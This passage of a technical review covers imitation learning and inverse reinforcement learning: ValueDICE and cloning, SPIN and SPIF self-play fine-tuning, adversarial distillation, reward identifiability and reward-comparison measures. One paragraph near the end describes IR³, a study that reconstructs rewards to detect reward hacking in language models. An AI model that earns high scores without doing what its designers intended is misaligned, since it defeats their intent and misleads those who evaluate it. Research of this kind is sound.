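Every state in this formula comes from the recordings, and the policy only supplies the actions it would take there. ν acts as a Q-function for the log ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's, and the policy learns to choose actions with low ν, so no separate reinforcement-learning algorithm is needed. Training is still a min-max game, and Kostrikov and colleagues alternate updates to the two networks as in GAIL. When the learner can act in the environment, they mix in its own experience at a 10% share.

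On simulated locomotion tasks with one complete demonstration, online ValueDICE matched or beat DAC, the version of GAIL that reuses old experience, on every task except Walker. ValueDICE also beat cloning when trained offline. With ten demonstrations, cloning matched the expert too.

### Why the offline game resembles cloning

The formula compares the learner's occupancy measure with the expert's without running the learner. But *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with a finite set of recordings, the objective provides no guidance in states the expert didn't visit, which is where cloning goes wrong.

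Their clearest case sets γ to zero. If the policy gives some probability to an action that never appears in the recordings for a state, the value of ν for that action occurs only in the first term of the objective, so the maximising player can raise it without limit. The policy can prevent this only by giving the action zero probability, as cloning does. Li, Xu and colleagues prove a related result for full trajectories with one demonstration and a table of states. In that setting, cloning gives the only policy that best matches the recorded occupancy measure, with mismatch measured as the sum of absolute differences. For ValueDICE itself with γ above zero, they have experiments and an argument but no proof.

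If the two objectives have the same solution, ValueDICE's original lead over cloning needs another explanation. Li, Xu and colleagues found that cloning from one demonstration did well early in training and then overfitted. With weight decay, it nearly matched the expert. ValueDICE also nearly matched the expert with its own regulariser, but did poorly without it. Regularisation can't fully explain the original lead, because Kostrikov and colleagues had given cloning the same regulariser as ValueDICE's policy. But their cloned policy also learned how much to vary its actions, and Li, Xu and colleagues found that learning this variance in the same network hurts cloning considerably.

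The tasks also made cloning unusually easy. Locomotion simulators are almost deterministic and start each episode from nearly the same position, so a policy that copies one complete run has little opportunity to drift. For GAIL, however, Ho and Ermon kept only scattered steps from each demonstration run. Keeping every 20th step of a 1,000-step run, for example, leaves only 50 state-action pairs. Part of GAIL's lead over cloning therefore comes from this thinning of the data.

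When ten demonstrations were thinned to every 20th step, ValueDICE failed even with access to the environment, while DAC still worked. The two methods have much the same objective, so neither the objective nor access explains the difference. Li, Xu and colleagues suspect the optimisation is responsible, because DAC stabilises its Q-values with a slowly changing copy of the network and ValueDICE doesn't.

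Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, also note that the logarithm and exponential in ValueDICE's objective bias gradient estimates from small batches. Their offline successor, SoftDICE, recovered the expert's policy from a single trajectory, but regularised cloning can nearly do the same if the trajectory is complete. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) reports that ValueDICE's success on HalfCheetah depended on which reinforcement-learning algorithm had produced the demonstrations.

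### Same data, same access

In the intensive-care test by Chan and van der Schaar, all the methods used the same recordings and network size. ValueDICE did about as well as cloning, and AVRIL was more accurate than both. Access can't explain AVRIL's lead, so the objective seems to matter offline, at least for predicting decisions. ValueDICE may have been at a disadvantage, because it was designed for continuous actions and Chan and van der Schaar had to adapt it. Their simulated control tasks are less suitable for this comparison because those tasks used thinned trajectories.

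*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found even less difference on real driving data. It compared three models trained on recordings of urban intersections in Ingolstadt: a network trained by behavioural cloning, a transformer trained the same way, and the first network with a GAIL-style discriminator added. Each model predicted a car's next 20 positions from 97 numbers describing the car, the lane and up to ten nearby road users. All three had average and final errors below 0.08 metres.

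Mohan and colleagues then altered the inputs slightly, in whichever direction would increase the error most. Repeating this moved the final predicted position by up to about 8 metres. The adversarially trained model was slightly more robust at some intersections, but not consistently.

The near tie is not surprising. The third model kept the supervised loss and added the discriminator as an extra term, and the discriminator compared paths predicted from recorded positions, not the results of driving. None of the models controlled the car, so the test couldn't detect compounding errors. Like the intensive-care test, it was run under the conditions where the theory predicts the smallest difference between the objectives.

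### Language models have no dynamics to learn

In text generation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. Sampling from a language model takes computation but no physical environment, so anyone who can train the model can also sample from it during training.

*Supervised fine-tuning*, the standard way to train a model on reference answers, is behaviour cloning, because it maximises the log-probability of each reference token given the text before it. Errors can compound here too, since a model that writes one odd sentence has to continue from text that the reference author would never have written. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, cites Foster and colleagues' result as a reason cloning can still work well for long answers. The result's conditions fit fairly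 well here, since a transformer uses the same weights at every position. They fit less well in distillation, because a small student model may be unable to copy its larger teacher exactly.

If practice helps mainly by revealing the dynamics, it should help a language model little, because the dynamics of text generation are already known. A model's own samples also contain no new information about the reference author. Any benefit must come from how the objective uses those samples, for example by affecting which errors remain in a model that can't imitate the author perfectly.

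The objective can matter even without new samples. The same review describes work that applied offline inverse reinforcement learning to a fixed set of reference answers. This method kept the model's answers more diverse than supervised fine-tuning did while maintaining task performance, and it also produced a reward function.

### Self-play as a min-max game

Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced *self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN) in 2024. Each round begins with the current model, π_k, writing its own answer y′ to every prompt in the training set, next to the reference answer y. The new model π then maximises the average of

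log sigmoid( β log(π(y)/π_k(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π_k(y′)) )

Here β is a scaling weight. Suppose β is 1 and the new model doubles the probability of the reference answer while cutting that of its old answer by a fifth. The two log ratios are 0.69 and −0.22, so the margin is 0.92. Raising the margin moves probability from the model's old answers to the references.

In their 2026 analysis, Li, Zhang and colleagues derive this from a game between a reward and a policy:

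max over r, min over π: E_ref[r] − E_π[r] − ψ(r)

The reward player tries to score reference answers above the model's. The policy player maximizes its own score minus β times the KL divergence from π_k, so its best response π is proportional to π_k exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_k), up to a constant for each prompt. A single language model can therefore fill both roles, so SPIN needs neither a separate discriminator nor policy gradients.

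Without the penalty ψ, rewards can grow without limit, and the reward player can turn even a tiny difference between the two sets of answers into an unlimited advantage. SPIN does not limit its rewards. In SPIF, Li, Zhang and colleagues replace SPIN's loss with squared errors that pull the log-ratio reward towards +1/c for reference answers and −1/c for the model's own, where c sets the strength of the penalty. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the references, the two pulls cancel and the model stops changing.

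Li, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the game approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√K over K rounds, with a constant that grows with the square of the largest reward. The theorem covers the average of all the policies and the average of all the rewards, whereas in practice people use only the last model. It also assumes that the model can represent the reference author's behaviour exactly. They acknowledge both limits. With three rounds, as in their main experiment, 1/√K is still 0.58, so the theorem guarantees little about the models they trained.

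The experiment used 50,000 conversations and three open models, with five random seeds. The table gives the average over four multiple-choice benchmarks after the third round. SPACE is another successor to SPIN.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
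| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPIN was no better than supervised fine-tuning on the same answers, so neither the game nor the model's own samples helped by itself. SPIF gained between 0.7 and 1.8 points over supervised fine-tuning, mostly because of the choice of penalty. The self-play methods also used extra computation to generate answers. Multiple-choice questions are also an indirect test of imitation, because they don't measure whether the model's writing resembles the references.

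Training was steadier with SPIF, whose gradient stayed between 10 and 100 in size, while SPIN's started near 10⁴ and then collapsed to about 10⁻⁴. One would expect this collapse once a large margin has flattened the sigmoid, much as an overconfident discriminator leaves GAIL's policy without guidance. It did less damage than one might expect from its size, since SPIN's average on the smallest model still rose in every round, from 64.0 to 64.4 to 64.8.

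### A discriminator for distillation

Distillation from a commercial model often has to use only the model's text, because the company doesn't release its token probabilities. The standard method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) replaced it with *generative adversarial distillation* (GAD), a design much closer to the original GAIL. A separate discriminator scores complete answers and learns to score the teacher's above the student's. The student learns by policy gradient to write answers that score higher.

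*SODA* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GAD, reports that GAD warms up both models before adversarial training. The student gets one round of supervised fine-tuning, and the discriminator is trained separately on pairs of answers. GAD is therefore cloning followed by adversarial training, and the warm-up presumably keeps the discriminator from beating the student too easily at the start.

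Ye and colleagues report that GAD consistently outperformed supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a set of everyday chat prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers. This is better evidence for practice than the self-play results, because GAD improved on cloning from the same teacher. However, GAD changed both the samples and the learned score at once. GPT-4o may also score answers higher for matching the teacher's style, which a discriminator can pick up easily.

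Ye and colleagues describe the discriminator's feedback as stable, but later work treats stability as a problem to solve. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends explicitly on which student answers the discriminator trains on. GAIL's reward depends on the current learner in the same way. The paper proposes keeping some comparisons in the discriminator's training data over time, while the student continues to learn from fresh answers. AIRL similarly trained its discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

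### A variational reward for every token

In 2024, the same year as SPIN, *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* applied AVRIL's variational objective to language models under the name AVA. Reward models usually learn only which of two complete answers people prefer. AVA instead infers a reward distribution for every token, so it can in principle show which part of an answer was good or bad.

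It adds two small output layers to one transformer. The first gives a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary, and these values define the policy. The second gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward. The training objective has AVRIL's three terms, the first of which is identical to supervised fine-tuning. On the icy lane, AVRIL's implied rewards were noisy because the transitions were random. Adding a token to a text always has the same result, so the only remaining noise comes from using the recorded next token instead of averaging over the tokens the policy might choose.

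AVA can also start from an existing language model by converting its token probabilities into Q-values. The published formula multiplies the probabilities by a constant α and applies a softmax, whereas the natural conversion would take their logarithms. The softmax flattens the probabilities severely unless α is large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 1, a token with probability 1 in the original model would end up with a probability of about 0.005%. According to the paper, the conversion is inexact and α needs tuning.

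A second version learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper reports that AVA outperformed standard reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of variational inference, because AVA also differs from the other methods in rewarding individual tokens. The self-play experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues don't isolate it either, because they didn't include a variational method.

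Cai and Yuan's X-KD later applied AVRIL's objective to distillation, with only the small gain described earlier.

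## What can a reader learn from a recovered reward?

People often model behaviour to understand whoever produced it. A hospital might want to know what its clinicians are trying to achieve, which it can't learn from a policy that predicts their next decision. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes two motives that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000 for inferring rewards: modelling how humans and animals learn, and building agents that behave well. They added that a reward is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) mentions another use, estimating how well a decision-maker would do under a different policy or in a changed environment.

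Chan and van der Schaar designed AVRIL partly for readers who want to learn from the recovered reward. They list "meaningful interpretation of the latent reward" as an advantage and say it is non-existent in adversarial methods. Whether that is true depends on what a reader wants from the reward.

### What "interpretable" can mean

A reader may want to evaluate the reward in a situation nobody recorded, or to know how certain the estimate is. Someone planning a change will care whether the reward still holds under new dynamics. Others just want to see what it favours. The methods do very differently on these four points:

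| Method | Can it be evaluated at any state? | Does it report uncertainty? | Does it hold under new dynamics? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Yes, but the output is nearly constant after successful training | No, it is a single classifier | No, it compares the expert with one learner under the old dynamics | Barely, since probing it mostly reveals how the learner differs from the expert |
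| AIRL | Yes, g is a separate function | No, it is a single function | Sometimes, if g depends only on the state and the other conditions hold | Through plots, or directly if g is linear |
| IQ-Learn | Only with the next state or a model of the dynamics | No, it has one set of Q-values | Not in general, because the implied reward depends on the old dynamics | Only after computing it from Q-values |
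| AVRIL | Yes, the encoder accepts any state | Yes, but its distributions are too narrow | No guarantee, because the prior chooses among shaped rewards | Through plots, or directly if the encoder is linear |
| QVIRL | Only with the next state or a model of the dynamics | Yes, and accurately on small grids | No guarantee, for the same reason as AVRIL | Through plots of its means and spreads |

The claim fits GAIL but not AIRL, which is designed to return a reward. Fu and colleagues published a map of the reward AIRL learned in their maze and noted that it contained little shaping.

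Neither GAIL nor AIRL provides a measure of how uncertain its reward is. AVRIL does, although Bajgar and colleagues found its estimates overconfident.

Chan and van der Schaar have a better argument against implied rewards such as IQ-Learn's. A reader can calculate these rewards offline only where the demonstrations include a next state, while AVRIL's encoder returns a reward for any input. But the encoder learned from the same recorded transitions, so its reward for an unfamiliar patient may be little more than a guess.

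### One policy, many explanations

Even a reward that is easy to evaluate and plot may not be the expert's. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains when the policy and the dynamics are known perfectly. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the rewards that produce a policy π are

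R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives a different reward, and v is then the expert's soft value function under that reward. No other rewards produce the same policy. A simple count explains the result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

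On the icy lane, the driver goes slow nine times in ten when on the road and chooses between slow and fast with equal probability when in the ditch. The value of being home is 0, and γ is one half. The first three columns below also set the value of the road to 0 and vary only the value of the ditch. The last column gives the only explanation in which the reward depends on the state alone. The bottom row shows the driver's predicted behaviour on a dry road, where going fast always gets the car home.

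| | Ditch value 0 | Ditch value −20 | Ditch value 10 | State-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, slow on the road | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −11.1 |
| Reward, fast on the road | −2.3 | 1.7 | −4.3 | −11.1 |
| Reward, slow in the ditch | −0.7 | −20.7 | 9.3 | −6.2 |
| Reward, fast in the ditch | −0.7 | −10.7 | 4.3 | −6.2 |
| Chance of going fast on a dry road | 10% | 86% | 1% | 50% |

In the first column, the driver dislikes speed and hardly minds the ditch. In the second, the driver enjoys speed and dreads the ditch, and in the third, the driver likes being in the ditch but hates driving fast. All four rewards produce exactly the same behaviour on the ice, so more recordings from the ice wouldn't help to choose between them. Yet they lead to completely different behaviour on the dry road. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision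 rules change when their circumstances change, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour can't be relied on to predict new behaviour.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions. There too, in a fixed environment, the reward can be identified only up to shaping and up to arbitrary changes in places the expert never goes.

The ambiguity grows if the reward may also depend on the next state. Suppose going fast on the ice gives a reward of −1 whatever the outcome. A reward of 4 for getting home and −8.5 for landing in the ditch has the same average, so it leads to the same choices. But on the dry road, the first version gives −1 and the second gives 4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Wherever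 the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward can be chosen that fits the old behaviour perfectly and has any average value under the new dynamics. This freedom disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, but the freedom to choose v remains.

How much the ambiguity in a recovered reward matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues judge an ambiguity by whether all the rewards consistent with the data lead to the same result in a given application. These rewards all lead to an optimal policy for the environment where the expert acted, but they give different answers about what the driver likes.

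Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and say that an unidentifiable model gives no meaningful understanding of the decision-maker. That seems too strong, because their own results suggest that a reader can learn something from a reward that is only partly identified. They call a model *weakly identifiable* if behaviour reveals the expert's preferences between whole trajectories, and *strongly identifiable* if it also reveals the reward of each step, up to a constant. With deterministic transitions, a single starting state and an expert who maximises reward plus entropy, the model is always weakly identifiable. A reader could then learn which trips the driver prefers without learning which part of a trip makes it good.

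When transitions are random, even that may be impossible to learn. In one of their examples, the expert's actions don't affect where it goes, so you can't tell from its behaviour which states have higher rewards.

### Restricting the reward

Researchers usually reduce the ambiguity by making the reward depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues prove that such a reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the only functions of the next state with the same average under every action are constant functions. This result corrects AIRL's condition that all states be linked, which is not enough by itself.

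The icy lane meets the corrected condition, so the table has only one state-only column. But a unique reward can still be wrong. If the driver dislikes speed, the state-only reward doesn't capture this and predicts a 50/50 choice on the dry road. It also gives the road a lower reward than the ditch, at −11.1 a step against −6.2.

In other problems, no state-only reward fits the policy. For the icy lane, the policy gives two equations (one comparison of slow and fast in each state) for two unknown values. A third action would add two more equations and no unknowns, so a solution would exist only by coincidence or because the expert's reward ignored actions. This may partly explain AIRL's poor state-only result on HalfCheetah.

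Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition on the dynamics but acknowledge that nobody can test it when the dynamics are unknown. Cao and colleagues' condition can't be tested then either. In intensive care, a researcher would have to estimate how every treatment affects a patient before finding out whether the reward could be recovered.

### What extra observations can settle

Watching the driver on a dry road would quickly distinguish the four explanations. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies are generally enough to identify a reward up to a constant, if the experts share the reward but face sufficiently different dynamics or have different discount factors. If the two settings differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. In a hospital, this approach would require recording clinicians under two sets of conditions and assuming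 their aims were the same in both.

The theorem also assumes that the discount factors are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the case where they are unknown. In a toy problem with two experts, each pair of assumed discount factors had exactly one reward, up to a constant, that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. So even when a second expert narrows the possible rewards to one for each pair of discount factors, that reward can still be wrong.

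A known deadline can also help identify the reward. If the task ends at a known time with a known final payoff, the expert's last decision depends only on its immediate reward and that payoff. Each earlier decision depends on one more step of future reward. Cao and colleagues show that observing these decisions can identify the reward up to a constant, provided the reward doesn't change over time and the available actions lead to varied enough futures.

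A reward can transfer even if it is not fully identified. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that it will transfer if the experts' environments have linearly independent transition matrices.

Another option is to ask people to compare behaviours. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between fragments of trajectories can determine the reward of every possible transition. Their result assumes that raters sometimes choose the worse fragment, and that how often they do so depends on the difference in total reward through an exact, known formula, with fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. The size of the difference can then be worked out from the frequency of mistakes, whereas a perfectly consistent rater's choices give only the order. Real raters are unlikely to follow the formula exactly, and real experts are unlikely to be exactly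 Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and colleagues list this mismatch among the limits of their results, along with the assumption of unlimited data.

### AVRIL's evidence from intensive care

Chan and van der Schaar don't know the clinicians' true reward, so they support the reward AVRIL recovers with two plots, a retraining test and a separate small grid where the reward is known.

One plot takes an average patient and varies only the blood oxygen level. As the level drops below the intensive-care average, the learned reward for ventilating the patient becomes much higher. This makes medical sense. A plot like this could expose an absurd reward, but it is weak evidence about preferences. Clinicians presumably ventilate patients because of what would happen otherwise, and Chan and van der Schaar themselves warn that a state-action reward absorbs some information about later consequences. A cloned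 policy's probability of ventilating would probably rise similarly. Part of the curve could also be extrapolation, because patients with very low oxygen and average values for everything else may be rare.

The encoder behind that plot is a neural network, so a reader can learn about it only by querying it at one point after another. Chan and van der Schaar therefore also fitted a state-only reward that is a linear function of the patient's measurements, though the policy could still be a neural network. This reward is a short list of weights, and blood pressure has the largest. They consider this plausible because blood pressure is an important sign of health that trauma and infection strongly affect.

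The linear reward is much easier to read, but it can't express some obvious preferences. Blood pressure can be too low or too high, but a linear reward must treat either every increase as an improvement or every increase as a harm. Weights are also hard to interpret individually when measurements move together, as many vital signs do, because weight can shift from one measurement to another with little effect on the model's predictions. Chan and van der Schaar say that linear models may slightly hurt performance. The greater danger is that a reader will mistake the list of weights for a finding about clinicians, when the researchers chose its linear form.

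On the small grid, AVRIL's uncertainty was highest in states the expert had rarely visited, as it should be. But counting visits in the demonstrations would produce almost the same map of uncertainty, and the map doesn't show whether the standard deviations are the right size.

### Why matching behaviour doesn't validate a reward

The retraining test sounds the most convincing. A new policy trained on AVRIL's frozen reward was about as good as the other methods at predicting clinicians' decisions. Chan and van der Schaar call this evidence that the reward is appropriate.

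All four drivers in the table would pass such a test, given enough data, because each reward leads back to the same policy. A reward that adds nothing to cloning would also pass. Setting v to zero everywhere in Cao and colleagues' formula gives R = log π, so one could clone the clinicians, use the logarithm of each action probability as the reward, and train a new policy on it with an entropy bonus. The new policy would match the clone. The retraining test can reveal that a reward has lost information about behaviour, a failure that GAIL's discriminator would exhibit, but it can't establish whether the reward describes what clinicians value.

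Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view in their defence of AIRL, arguing that a bad reward can't produce a good policy, so a good policy guarantees a good reward. For support they cite Kim and colleagues, who define a model as identifiable if two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when the rewards are equivalent. But only some models have this property, and the definition doesn't show that the tasks AIRL is used for have it.

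Experiments contradict the argument too. In one maze test, AIRL's own policy did well, but its finished reward was nearly useless for training new agents. On the grids used by Bajgar and colleagues, AVRIL predicted actions fairly well, but a policy optimised for its mean reward did worse than acting at random. The grids were a harder test than the hospital records because the new policy could reach states the expert had never visited, where the inferred reward bore little relation to the true one.

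### Comparing rewards directly

If the true reward is known, as in a simulator, a researcher can compare the learned reward with it. Subtracting one from the other is no use, since two rewards can differ everywhere and still be equivalent. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, the source of that maze test, proposes a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that ignores shaping and scale. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

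C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where the average is over actions A and states S and S′ drawn independently from fixed distributions, with the same one for both states. Adding a shaping term to R leaves C unchanged, because the added parts cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation r between the two standard forms and reports √((1 − r)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites.

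In the building with two doors, the true reward was 0 in the hall, 1 in room A and −1 in room B. The alternative reward of −2, 5 and 3 worked in that building but not in a changed one. If every state has equal weight, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.28 and the EPIC distance is 0.60. EPIC therefore detects a difference that no amount of watching the robot in the original building could reveal.

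It does so by including steps the building doesn't allow, such as going directly from one room to the other. This helps when the reward has to work in new buildings. It can also mislead, because a learned reward's values for impossible steps are guesses, and two rewards may look far apart only because those guesses differ.

EPIC can compare the rewards recovered in several training runs even when the true reward is unknown. A large distance between them would indicate that the data and the method's assumptions don't determine the reward. A small distance is harder to interpret, since every run may share the same wrong assumption.

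Evaluations from 2026 combine direct and indirect tests. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots the learned reward against the true one for every state and action, and the match is closer in a road-navigation task than in a firefighting one. The paper also tests whether the learned rewards rank behaviour as the true ones do, and finds that they reproduce the original preferences quite well. Reporting both is sensible because a reader who wants to predict choices can tolerate errors that would mislead someone reading the reward step by step.

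*IR³* (2026) applies the direct approach to reward hacking in language models, where a model earns high scores without doing what its designers wanted. The fidelity test uses five known reward models, each of which shapes the behaviour of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. The method reconstructs a reward from how the behaviour changed, and the researchers compare it with the known one. Access to the model from before the change is an advantage over having only ordinary demonstrations. But nobody has a known reward for human experts, so good results on language models would be weak evidence about the intensive-care case.

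*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) relies on indirect tests. In a maze and a simulated kitchen, it measures how well the recovered reward supports control, and reports the best or nearly the best final performance in most settings. For the harder Push-T and pen-turning tasks, it checks whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. These are good tests for someone who needs a reward to train robots, but shaping affects neither, so they can't show that the reward of an individual step means anything.

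### Describing more than the reward

A correct reward could still be a poor summary of a person. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) point out that someone studying a clinician may want to know how aggressive the treatment is or how flexible the decisions are, and that both are hard to tell from a reward function. One of these critics, van der Schaar, also co-wrote AVRIL.

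The framework begins with a *planner*, which turns parameters into behaviour. These parameters can include a reward and a discount factor, but also mistaken beliefs about the environment. An *inverse planner* infers the parameters from behaviour. Before using it, the researcher chooses which parameters to fix as a standard of good decision-making and which to infer as a description of the person. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the special case that assumes nearly ideal decision-making and infers only the reward.

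Jarrett and colleagues' main example, *inverse bounded rational control*, assumes an agent that maximises

expected reward − α × (decision complexity) − β × (specification complexity) − η × (recognition complexity)

Each complexity term measures how far the agent departs from a default. The first concerns its choice of actions, the second its assumptions about how the environment works, and the third how it updates its beliefs after new observations. (This β is unrelated to the Boltzmann β.) For example, an agent with a large α rarely departs from its default actions, even when doing so would earn more reward. Comparing such numbers for two clinicians could be easier than comparing two neural-network rewards. The approach works best with simple models, and Jarrett and colleagues argue that medicine already uses them, for instance by dividing dementia into two to four stages.

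The framework makes its assumptions explicit but still depends on them. Jarrett and colleagues cite a result that behaviour alone reveals nothing useful about a planner's parameters if any planner is possible. Fixing the reward makes the other parameters easier to identify, but any error in the reward then distorts their estimates. On the icy lane, for example, the recorded choices determine only the product of the driver's reliability and preference. If a researcher assumes a preference twice as strong as the real one, the driver will look half as reliable as they really are.
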